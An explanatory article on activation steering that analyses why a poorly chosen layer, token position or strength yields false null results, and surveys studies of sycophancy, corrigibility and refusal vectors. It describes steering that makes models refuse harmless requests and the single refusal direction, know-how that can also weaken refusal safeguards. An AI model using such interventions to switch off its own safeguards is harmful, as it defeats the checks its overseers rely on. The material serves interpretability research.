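# Layer and token-position choice as a source of false null results in activation steering

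## What is activation steering, and what does a failed attempt seem to show?

Activation steering is a way to change a language model's behaviour without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. While the model processes a text, a researcher adds a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally, and compares the output with the output without the vector. The vector stands for a concept, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. Developers use the technique to control models, and researchers also use it as an experiment. If adding a vector for flattery makes a model flatter more, that is evidence that the model represents flattery internally and that the representation helps produce the behaviour.

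The experiment is harder to interpret when adding the vector doesn't change the model's behaviour, which is called a null result. The concept may play no part in the behaviour, but it's also possible that the vector was added in the wrong place. A vector that has no effect at one layer and token position may have a large effect at another. A null result that would have been positive at a different layer or position is called a false null.

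### Where a vector can go

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers; SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, has 36. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector for each token the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

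Tokens can influence one another only through attention. An attention head reads the residual stream at earlier tokens and writes the result into the stream at the current one. The other main part of a layer, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final state of the stream into logits, a score for every possible next token (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). The model predicts each token of a reply from the stream at the token just before it, so information computed at the user's tokens affects the reply only if attention carries it forward.

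Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. A chat template wraps each message in control tokens that mark who is speaking, and in many models it ends with tokens that open the assistant's reply. The format can differ even between two models fine-tuned from the same base. The control tokens between the user's message and the reply are called post-instruction tokens. They have no content of their own, but they are the last tokens the model processes before it answers, which makes them a tempting place to read or add a concept.

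### Making the vector and adding it

Take sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A common recipe for a sycophancy vector is the difference of means: average the activations on examples that show the concept, average them on examples that do not, and subtract. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the letter of the other answer. For N questions the vector at a given layer is

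v = (1/N) Σ [ a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋) ]

where a(p, c) is the residual stream at the answer letter when the question p ends with the answer c. The two versions match up to that last letter, so most of what they share cancels. The letter itself can still leak in. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, who built such vectors from 450 questions for three small open models, made "A" the sycophantic answer in exactly half of them, since otherwise the average would partly encode a taste for one letter.

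Using the vector takes one line of arithmetic, which *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy steering, writes as

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen place, h′ is what the later layers receive instead, and α is the coefficient. A positive α pushes towards sycophancy and a negative one pushes away from it. The strength of the push depends on the dose, which is the size of the added vector relative to the residual stream, so the raw coefficient means little by itself. With vectors scaled to length one, *Playing Devil's Advocate* used coefficients of 2000 on a Gemma model and 200 on a Qwen model. Yang and colleagues express α in standard deviations of the activations along the vector, so that a given α is a comparable push at every layer.

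Activation steering requires choosing two sites, which studies often report together. The extraction site is the layer and token from which the researcher computes v. The injection site is the layer and token or tokens where the researcher adds it. Panickssery and colleagues extracted at the answer letter and injected at every token after the user's prompt. Yang and colleagues also extracted at the answer letter, but injected at every token, including the user's prompt. A poor choice of either site can make steering fail. If the model does not represent sycophancy at the extraction site, the vector will point in an irrelevant direction, and adding it at the right site will not help. A good vector can also fail if nothing downstream of the injection site responds to it.

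### The inference from a null

Suppose a researcher in model psychology, the study of language models with concepts borrowed from the psychology of people, wants to know whether sycophancy is a real internal trait of SmolLM3-3B or only a pattern in its wording. The researcher builds a sycophancy vector at layer 12, a third of the way through the network, and adds it there while the model answers users who hold dubious beliefs. The replies come out no more sycophantic than before. The researcher concludes that the model has no causally active representation of sycophancy. Written out, the argument runs:

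1. If the model had a representation of sycophancy that drives its behaviour, adding the vector at layer 12 would change the behaviour.
2. Adding the vector at layer 12 did not change the behaviour.
3. Therefore the model has no such representation.

The logic is valid, so any fault must lie in a premise, and the weak one is the opening conditional. It holds only if sycophancy could have affected the reply at layer 12, at the tokens where the researcher added the vector. With that assumption included, the null result means that either the representation is missing or inactive, or the site was wrong, but it does not show which.

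Yang and colleagues ran almost this experiment at every third layer. They gave SmolLM3-3B 20 prompts built around plausible but misguided beliefs and had another language model score the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Without steering, the average score was 23.0. At layer 12, the best of three positive steering strengths changed the average by −1.5 points. At layer 15, the same procedure raised it by 26.5 points, to 49.5. Twenty prompts is a small sample, and the standard error on that rise is 6.7, but scores rose on 14 prompts and fell on none, while random vectors of the same size raised the score by only about 4 points on average. Our researcher's null at layer 12 was therefore false, but the extraction and injection layers moved together, so we can't tell from the sweep which of the two was the wrong choice.

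Avoiding layer 12 as a rule would not have helped either. In Tülu 3 8B, another of the three models, steering at layer 12 gave a rise of 20.2 points. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a search over five layers in 32-layer models that selected layer 24 or 28 each time, well past the middle. There does not seem to be a default layer for sycophancy that a researcher could pick without testing.

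Published work makes similar inferences, usually with more care than the imaginary researcher took. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a loss still on paper than after one they have settled. In Gemma 3 4B, they found a direction at layer 18 that separates paper outcomes from settled ones, with the settled version scoring higher in 91% of held-out pairs. They then added that direction at layer 18, at the final token, on 648 prompts that asked for a wager and a risk rating. The median change was zero at every strength they tried. They favour the explanation that the direction tracks whether an outcome is settled but has no connection to the model's choice of numbers.

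That may be right, but one of Walsh and Barkett's supporting arguments is weaker than it looks. They reason that if the dose had simply been too small, a negative coefficient should at least have reversed the effect, and it did not. But a vector too weak to raise the wager would also be too weak to lower it, and a vector added at a site that the rest of the model doesn't use would have no effect in either direction. They tested only one layer and one token position, limit their null result to that configuration, and name a sweep over layers 14 to 22 and over token positions as the next step. A similar vector at layer 18 did raise the share of "settled" answers from 14% to about 20% when the model was asked to classify each outcome as paper or settled, although faulty prompts make that result uncertain.

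Neuroscientists have debated the same inference for longer. If a magnetic pulse to the scalp disturbs a patch of cortex and the subject's performance does not change, the patch may not be needed for the task. de Graaf and Sack (2018), in *When and How to Interpret Null Results in NIBS* (non-invasive brain stimulation), list other possible explanations: the pulse missed the relevant region, it reached the region but did not affect the neurons, or the experiment had too few subjects to detect the effect. Aim alone makes a large difference. In their earlier work, a significant effect needed 5 participants when a brain scan of each person guided the coil, and 47 when they placed it by a landmark on the skull. They still see value in null results, which are more credible the more of these explanations the design rules out. Language model researchers are better placed to do this than neuroscientists,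 who cannot put the coil everywhere. Yang and colleagues needed about five GPU-hours to test every layer of SmolLM3-3B at every strength on multiple-choice questions.

### Three ways for the site to be wrong

The concept may not yet have formed at the chosen layer. Early layers process a token before the model has combined it with much of its context, and the model may compute a concept like "this user wants agreement" only later. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for refusing and complying answers were still mixed together at layer 9 but formed separate clusters at layer 10. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes the strong claim that no steering method can work where a concept is not yet in the residual stream. This is surely true of extracting a vector, since there is nothing to extract, but it is less obvious for injecting one. Panickssery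 and colleagues found that a vector from layer 13 sometimes worked even better at earlier layers, so a researcher may be able to supply a concept before the model has computed it.

Steering may fail because the model has already used the concept by the layer where the vector is added. Changing the residual stream there is too late, even if the concept can still be easily detected in it. When Panickssery and colleagues added the layer-13 vector at later layers instead, its effect fell steeply around layer 17, and they suggest this as a possible explanation. Later layers can also cancel the change, which is called self-repair. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes a vector that was detectable at the layer where the researchers added it but faded within a few layers and didn't change the output.

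Steering may also fail because the model doesn't read the concept at that token. If no attention head at a later layer carries the added vector from that token's residual stream to the tokens where the model generates its reply, the vector won't affect the reply. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that vectors added at the image tokens had less and less effect at deeper layers, and that erasing those tokens altogether did little damage from about halfway through the model. The model had evidently read the image tokens earlier, so this is also a case of a concept already used. The failures overlap because each steering site is defined by both a layer and a token.

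### Nulls with other causes

A null result can also arise at a good site. Panickssery and colleagues report a near-null in Llama 2 13B Chat, where adding the sycophancy vector at layer 13 changed the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. The layer may be the cause, since their sweep usually put the best layer for that model at 14 or 15, but there are other possible causes. The vector may be poor. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction fits the behaviour badly. The steering strength may be too small to matter, or so large that the text becomes incoherent. The concept may have no causal role, in which case the imaginary researcher's conclusion was correct. Or the outcome measure may miss the change. At layer 15 of SmolLM3-3B, where steering more than doubled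 the sycophancy of written replies, Yang and colleagues found that the multiple-choice score fell whether they added or subtracted the vector, because steering pushed the model towards one letter regardless of which answer agreed with the user.

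## What can a vector added at one layer and one token affect?

If no path through the layers and attention heads connects the injection site to the reply, the vector cannot change the reply, whatever concept it represents, so a null result is certain before the experiment is run. At many other sites, a path exists but is too weak to produce a noticeable effect.

### The route from the injection to the reply

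Write h_i^(ℓ) for the residual stream of token i after layer ℓ. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, describe what the next layer does in two steps:

u_i = h_i^(ℓ) + Attn(h_1^(ℓ), …, h_i^(ℓ))

h_i^(ℓ+1) = u_i + FFN(u_i)

Attn is the attention step and FFN is the feed-forward network.

Suppose a researcher adds αv to token 5 of a 20-token prompt, after layer 12 of a 36-layer model. Tokens 1 to 4 never change, because they cannot attend to later tokens. Token 5 carries the vector into layer 13, where it affects both steps of that layer. Tokens 6 to 20 stay the same until the attention step of layer 13, where each can pick up part of the change from token 5. From layer 14 on, they can also pick it up from one another. After layer 36, the model uses the stream of token 20 to compute the probabilities for the first token of the reply. That token and every later token of the reply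 can also attend to token 5 in layers 13 to 36.

At each layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector from each token's residual stream. An attention head at the current token compares its query vector with the earlier tokens' keys to set attention weights, which sum to one, and then averages the values using those weights. Adding a vector to one token can therefore affect later tokens only by changing what a head copies from that token or how strongly the head attends to it. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discarded the stored keys and values in six models, recomputed them from the residual stream, and got exactly the same text.

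Models normally store the prompt's keys and values and reuse them throughout the reply, so a single edit to the prompt's activations can affect the whole reply. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the stored keys and values once, before the reply begins. But a vector added to the residual stream after layer 12 only changes keys and values from layer 13 up, and a vector added at a later layer changes fewer of them. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes steering at layer 40, in the middle of the range where its probe was most accurate, so that half the network's layers came after the intervention.

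### Where the effect is exactly zero

Written as a formula, the model's prediction at the current token, n, after the last layer, L, is

p(next token) = softmax( Norm(h_n^(L)) W )

Norm rescales the stream, and W, the unembedding matrix, converts it into logits. No other token's stream appears in the formula.

Let n be the final token of the prompt, and add αv after layer L to some earlier token i. This changes the model's prediction for token i+1, but that prediction is unused because token i+1 is already in the prompt. No attention step remains to carry the vector to token n, and the model computes no keys or values from h_i^(L) that the reply's tokens could attend to. The reply is therefore the same as without steering, for any α and v.

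A vector added after the last layer, L, at the final prompt token directly changes only the probabilities of the first generated token. The probabilities for the rest of the reply change only if the model picks a different first token, and then they can change a great deal because the model is continuing from a different opening. A vector added one layer earlier can also affect the rest of the reply directly, because the last layer computes keys and values from h_i^(L−1), and both the final prompt token and the tokens in the reply can attend to them.

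Many studies also add the vector at every token of the reply, so the effect is no longer exactly zero. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, separates interventions on the prompt from interventions on the text generated so far. Even when every token is steered, a vector added after the last layer mostly affects the first word of the reply.

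In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one layer at a time, to make models better at mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector alone closed over half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training. Its cosine similarity with the unembedding vectors was highest for the token "To", at 0.37. The researchers added the vector at every token, but its largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the reply. Appending "To" to each prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

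The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the favoured opening was "Step" and the best cosine was 0.12. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, appending "Step" did better than adding the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector did worse because it kept disturbing later tokens.

A last-layer experiment mainly tests whether a concept has a characteristic first word. Refusal often does. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, they steered only the final prompt token, and the model wrote "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. It's much less clear what the first word of a sycophantic answer or a cautious bet would be, so a null result for those concepts after the last layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes steering as depending on which tokens the vector favours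 when it passes through the unembedding, and after the last layer that is the only thing steering can depend on.

A vector added at the penultimate layer can affect more of the model's computation than one added at the last layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the penultimate-layer vector improved accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. When Sinii and colleagues added the penultimate-layer vector after the final attention step instead, over half of its gain remained, which suggests that it acts mainly through the feed-forward network.

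### A small worked example

Consider a model in which only one component uses a concept direction v, of length one. That component is an attention head in layer 2. It reads from one particular prompt token with an attention weight of 0.5, doubles whatever it finds along v, and adds the result to an output score, such as the score for refusing. The effect of an injection is then

shift = (amount added along v) × (attention weight) × (gain)

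| Injection | Calculation | Shift in output score |
|---|---|---|
| 4v before layer 2, at the token the head reads | 4 × 0.5 × 2 | 4 |
| 4v after layer 2, at the same token | the head has already run | 0 |
| 4v before layer 2, at a token with attention weight 0 | 4 × 0 × 2 | 0 |
| A vector of length 4 with cosine 0.1 to v, before layer 2, at the token the head reads | 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 | 0.4 |

The model is the same in all four cases, so the concept drives the output in each. If random variation between prompts is about one point, a researcher would report an effect in the first case and a null in the other three.

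Turning up the coefficient helps with only one of those nulls. Ten times the badly extracted vector would shift the score by 4, although the part of it that is unrelated to v would also be ten times larger and could damage the text. Ten times zero is still zero. Attention weights in real models are rarely all or nothing, and Zhu and Zhu work out how much extra strength a poorly read token needs. To replace a push of strength λ at a set of tokens with a push at a single token j, the strength at j should be

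β = λ × (total attention weight on the set) / (attention weight on j)

If a head gives the set of tokens a total weight of 0.5 and gives token j only 0.05, a vector added at j alone has to be ten times as strong to match the effect of adding it at every token in the set. This assumes that adding the vector doesn't change the attention weights. Tests on 100 prompts with OLMo 3 7B supported this prediction for attention outputs. Of the strengths tested, the predicted one came closest to reproducing the effect of steering 128 tokens.

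### The first-order formula

In a real model, thousands of components respond to an injection at once, and nobody can multiply out the routes by hand. Calculus gives a shortcut. Let M be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the score for "Sorry" minus the score for "Sure" at the start of the reply. Let g be the gradient of M with respect to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token i, which is the direction in which a small push there would raise M fastest. Then

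change in M ≈ α (v · g) = α × |v| × |g| × cos(v, g)

In the worked example, g before layer 2 at the token the head reads is 0.5 × 2 × v = v, so the formula gives 4 × 1 = 4. When a vector is added at several tokens, the approximate effect is the sum of the terms for each token, and terms with opposite signs can cancel. Attribution patching uses the same approximation to estimate the effect of replacing an activation without running the replacement. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the approximation for a general change δ to the activation, and steering is the case where δ = αv.

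Each kind of poor layer or token choice makes a factor on the right-hand side small. If the model had not formed the concept at the extraction site, v points in an unrelated direction and the cosine is near zero. If later computation doesn't use the activation at the steered token, the whole gradient is near zero, and it is exactly zero when the vector is added after the last layer at an earlier prompt token. If the model has already used the concept, the gradient may still be large because later layers use the token for other purposes, but its component along v is small. If later layers cancel the change, the result also shrinks, because the gradient sums the effects along all paths.

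Steering can have little effect either because the added vector is too small or because the output is insensitive to it at that layer and token. The effect depends on the product of the vector's size, α|v|, and that sensitivity, so a null result at one site and one strength shows only that the product was small, not which factor made it small.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats the rest of the model as if it responded in a straight line. Zhang and Wang give the size of the error:

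error = ½ α² vᵀHv + a smaller remainder

H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the stream changes. The formula's estimate grows in proportion to α, but the main error term grows with α², so doubling α doubles the relative error. The relative error is also largest where v · g is close to zero, which makes the formula harder to use for finding false nulls because it is least reliable at the sites where it predicts a null result.

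Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the intervention. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component they changed, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In an earlier comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the linear estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were on average about twice their size.

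The error of a linear estimate also depends on direction, so the estimate may be good for most of a vector but badly wrong for the rest. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the first token's probability with respect to the steering vector, for four behaviours at three layers in each of three models. The largest curvature they estimated was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. An ordinary contrastive vector had only 1 to 5% of its squared length along the most curved directions, but steering along that part alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions.

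The formula can entirely miss an effect that passes through attention. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.001, and the injection raises the token's score by 6.9 by making its key match the query better. The softmax function that turns scores into weights is almost flat at that point, so a linear estimate predicts a new weight of about 0.008, but the real weight rises to about 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight *a* becomes large only once the score changes by about log(1/*a*). *AtP* (2024) describes the resulting false negatives in attribution patching. The worked example assumed a fixed weight of 0, but in a real model a strong enough vector might make a head attend to a token that previously had almost no weight. A gradient near zero is a reason to expect a null result there, but confirming it requires running the injection.

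Very large coefficients fail for a different reason. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that as the coefficient on a vector v added at every token grows, the output scores approach Norm(±v)W, which doesn't depend on the prompt. In experiments on eleven models, the probability of most words related to the concept rose with the coefficient, peaked and then fell as a few tokens, sometimes punctuation, came to dominate the output. A researcher who tried only coefficients beyond the peak could find no sign of the concept in the text and conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

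Weak steering can also produce a false null result, even when it works as intended. As steering strength increases, the probability of a concept usually follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that on the flat part, token probabilities may be changing while the words remain too rare to appear in sampled replies. Measuring the probabilities would detect a change that a judge reading twenty replies would miss.

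### Why the same vector is a weaker push at later layers

Each layer adds its output f to the stream, and *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) writes out what this does to the stream's length:

|h + f|² = |h|² + 2 (h · f) + |f|²

The residual stream vector gets longer at each layer unless the layer's output, f, points substantially against what is already there. The study found that this length grows roughly exponentially with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that, even without steering, the longer the vector is, the harder it is for a later layer to change it much.

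A researcher who adds a vector faces the same problem, because layers normalise the stream before they read it. Qasim and colleagues note that with RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, multiplying the whole stream by a constant doesn't change what the layer receives. The vector's effect therefore depends on its dose, which is its length divided by the stream's. Adding 4v to a stream of length 20 gives a dose of 0.2, which falls to 0.02 if the stream's length is 200. If the head in the worked example read a normalised stream, making the stream ten times longer would cut the shift from 4 to about 0.4, the same as for the badly extracted vector.

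Because the residual stream grows with depth, a fixed vector added with the same coefficient at every layer becomes weaker relative to the stream at later layers. When Panickssery and colleagues moved a layer-13 vector to later layers, this growth could have caused part of the drop in its effect, though gradual growth doesn't easily explain a steep fall around one layer. A difference of means computed separately at each layer may grow along with the stream, which would reduce the problem. Scaling every vector to length one removes that growth, so the problem returns in full.

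The usual remedy is to set the push as a fraction of the stream's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

h′ = h + α |h| v̂

where v̂ is the vector scaled to length one, and tries α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses the average length over the steered tokens instead, which gives a weaker relative push at tokens whose streams are unusually long.

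A steering vector can have different effects at two layers even when its size relative to the residual stream is the same. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled each steering coefficient by the stream's length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. At layer 24, steering stopped working and the text became incoherent. The paper attributes this to the added vector being about 2.5 times larger. That explanation seems incomplete, because the stream was also 2.5 times longer, so the relative change should have been about the same. Layer 24 is 92% of the way through the model, and the few layers left may have had little capacity to turn the change into coherent text.

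### An injection one layer too late

A researcher who has chosen the layer and token carefully can still add the vector one layer away from the intended one, because software libraries number layers differently. Some use layer 0 for the token vectors that enter the model, and others use it for the model's first layer.

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) studied simple two-player games in three 80-layer models. They extracted a direction for how strongly the payoffs favoured one action, then added it at the token just before the answer. Their recording and steering code numbered layers differently, so each injection landed one layer after the extraction site with the same label. The cosine similarity between the added direction and one fitted at the layer where it landed was 0.91 to 0.98 across the models at layer 65, but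 only 0.57 to 0.77 at layer 79.

If the locally fitted direction is the one the model uses, the first-order formula implies that the mistake reduced the effect by less than a tenth at layer 65 and by up to 43% at layer 79. Losses of this size could hide a modest effect but would not turn a strong one into a null. Cosines between layers are an imperfect guide to how much of the effect is lost, though. Sinii and colleagues found that the change caused by a vector trained for an early layer soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers, yet the early vector still improved accuracy.

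The layer numbering matters more for interpreting one of the study's nulls. Ferraz and colleagues worried that their direction might favour one of the two answer letters, so they repeated the steering with that component removed. The effect largely survived at layer 65 and fell to about zero at layer 79. They concluded that the late effect came mostly from overlap with the answer letters, while the earlier one was more consistent with a representation of the incentive itself. But one layer after layer 79 of 80 is the end of the network, where the preference between the two letters depends only on the component they had removed, apart from a small rescaling by the final normalisation. Any vector without that component would have had almost no effect there, whether or not the models used the incentive at that depth.

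## Which layers worked in contrastive addition, refusal and persona studies?

Researchers can work out mathematically where a vector can have no effect, but they need experiments to find where a given concept will steer the model best. They usually run a layer sweep, repeating the same intervention at many layers and comparing the effects. Most published sweeps have roughly the same shape, with little effect in the early layers, a peak somewhere inside the network and a decline towards the end. The position of the peak varies much more than the shape, sometimes between two studies of the same model.

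### Contrastive activation addition in Llama 2

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues tested steering at each layer of the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B. Both models are now out of date, but later studies still use the method. They tested seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. For each behaviour, they computed a separate vector at every layer and added it at that same layer with coefficients of 1 and −1. They then measured the effect on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions per behaviour.

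In the 32-layer 7B model, the effects peaked at layer 13 and adjacent layers. In the 40-layer 13B model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15. Adding the corrigibility vector at layer 13 of the 13B model, close to the usual peak, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

Steering Llama 2 worked best at similar layers for all seven behaviours. But the vectors all came from questions with a choice between A and B, and the test questions had the same format, so the shared peak may partly reflect where the model selects an option in any two-way question. The similar peaks are therefore not enough reason to run only one sweep per model, or to assume that the best layer for corrigibility will also work for sycophancy.

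Layer 13 was less dependable when the 7B model wrote its own answers and GPT-4 rated them on a ten-point scale. With a coefficient of 1, the corrigibility vector raised the average corrigibility rating from 2.82 to 4.70, but the refusal vector left the average refusal rating unchanged at 4.62. A larger coefficient might have changed the refusal rating too. But a researcher who picked layer 13 from the multiple-choice sweep and then tested refusal in free text at the same strength would have found no effect.

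In the activations that Panickssery and colleagues plotted, A answers separated from B answers at every layer. Answers that showed a behaviour began to separate from those that didn't about a third of the way through the network, usually suddenly, as at layer 10 for refusal in the 7B model. The steering effect peaked about three layers later, so the layer where a concept first becomes visible isn't necessarily the best place to steer it.

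"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" also tested the layer-13 vector at other layers. The vector worked at earlier layers too, so the paper concludes that it represents the behaviour generally and isn't specific to one layer. Its effect fell steeply near layer 17, which the paper suggests is because the model had already used the information by then.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that both experiments are limited because they used one multiplier for the whole sweep and tried others only at the best-performing layer. A layer that needed twice the steering strength would have lost the comparison even if it could have produced a larger effect. This problem affects the main sweep less, because they left each layer's vector at its natural length.

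The transfer test used one fixed vector, so its dose shrank with depth. If the stream grew by 10% per layer, the dose would be a third higher at layer 10 than at layer 13, and about a third lower at layer 17. That alone might explain why the vector seemed to work better at some earlier layers. It could also account for some of the fall at layer 17, but only repeating the test with a constant dose could show how much.

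### The refusal direction in thirteen chat models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched across layers and token positions as part of their method. For each of 13 open chat models, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and post-instruction token. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

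They scored each candidate direction in three ways, using a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The first score measures how much the model's refusals of harmful requests depend on the direction. The second measures whether adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests. The third measures how much ordinary answers depend on the direction, and lower is better. For each model, they chose the candidate on which refusal depends most, among those that passed a threshold on each of the other two scores and came from the first 80% of the layers.

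They excluded the last 20% of layers because they wanted a direction for the concept itself, and a direction found there might only represent the words that open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". This precaution is sensible, but it means their results can't show whether the late layers work.

The table lists their choices in order of depth, with layers numbered from 0. The last column gives the average log-odds that the reply opens with a typical refusal word after the vector is added to a harmless prompt. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means about 95%, and 6 means above 99%.

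| Model | Chosen layer | Depth | Token | Induced refusal (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% | last | 5.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% | fifth from end | 0.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | fifth from end | 7.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% | last | 5.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% | last | 6.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 53% | last | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% | second from end | 6.7 |
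| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 58% | last | 1.6 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 62% | last | 1.9 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% | last | 1.6 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% | fifth from end | 2.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% | last | 2.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% | last | 1.9 |

Arditi and colleagues then added each vector at every token in the layer it came from while the model responded to 100 new harmless instructions. Models that normally answered such requests began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that the information could be dangerous.

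In nine of the 13 models, the chosen vector came from the last token of the prompt. In the two Llama-3 models, it came from the marker that closes the user's message, four tokens earlier. The chosen layer varied more, from about a quarter to more than three-quarters of the way through the network. Neither model family nor size explains this variation well. In the three Llama-2 models, the chosen layers range from 26% to 65% depth, with the shallowest in the largest model.

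The table doesn't fully show where refusal can be steered, though. It lists only the top-ranked candidate for each model, and one several layers away may have been nearly as good. Candidates were also ranked by how much refusal relies on the direction, and they needed only a minimum score for inducing refusal. The chosen candidate in Llama-3 70B barely met that minimum, with a score that corresponds to a 53% chance of refusal, so a search for the best place to add a vector might well have picked a different layer. In Qwen 72B, the chosen layer was the second-deepest that the 80% rule allowed, so the best candidate may have been in a layer the rule excluded.

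Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied the same selection procedure to three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and Meta's finished Instruct model. They selected layer 11 in all three, but the selected token was fourth from the end in the base model, second from the end in the fine-tuned version, and last in the Instruct model.

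This is weak evidence that refusal moves towards the reply as training proceeds. The fine-tuned version comes from Tülu 3, a separate project that started from the same base model, so the three models are not successive stages of one training run. Du and colleagues also wrote their own prompt template for the base model but used the official templates for the other two, so the same position counted from the end of the prompt can be a different kind of token. In Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the layer and token were the same in the base and finished models.

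Du and colleagues also found that steering at an effective layer can fail when the vector comes from a different model. Llama 3.1 Instruct refused none of 100 harmless prompts without steering and all of them when they added its own refusal vector at layer 11. It refused 98% with the vector from the fine-tuned version, but only 8% with the base model's vector, also from layer 11. A researcher who had only the base model's vector would have reported almost no effect at a layer where refusal is very easy to induce.

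Base-model vectors don't always fail in this way. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from base Llama 2 7B worked well in the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15. However, they tested multiple-choice answers, while Du and colleagues counted refusals in free text.

### Character traits

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, built steering vectors for user personas, such as a curious or selfish user, and measured how they changed whether Llama 2 13B answered sensitive requests. They tested every other layer from 5 to 39 and found the strongest effects around layer 13. They tentatively suggest that the model has mostly finished processing the input by that layer but has not yet fully turned to predicting the next token.

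Later work has concentrated on the model's own character. Researchers usually build a persona vector from pairs of system prompts, one telling the model to show a trait and the other telling it not to. The model answers the same questions under both prompts, and the researchers average the activations over all tokens of each reply, then take the difference of means. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Steering at the Source* for six traits, including sycophancy, evil and humour, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

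The direction of each persona vector changed gradually across the early layers. It then turned sharply when one attention step added its output to the residual stream, at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and layer 14 of 32 in Llama. After that, it stayed nearly the same until the end of the network. The pattern held for all six traits.

To test whether these layers matter causally, Izawa and colleagues extracted a separate vector from the output of every attention step and every feed-forward step. They added each vector back to the output it came from, with a coefficient of 2.5. The trait score rose substantially only at the attention steps they had already identified, except that Qwen's hallucination score rose at layer 19 instead of 20. Steering the feed-forward outputs had very little effect at any layer.

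Most sites in this experiment gave nulls for traits that the models can clearly express. These nulls don't show that the residual stream at those layers is a bad place to steer, because adding the full persona vector there is a different intervention. If an attention step adds little information about the trait, the vector extracted from its output may be short or irrelevant, and multiplying it by 2.5 may still have little effect.

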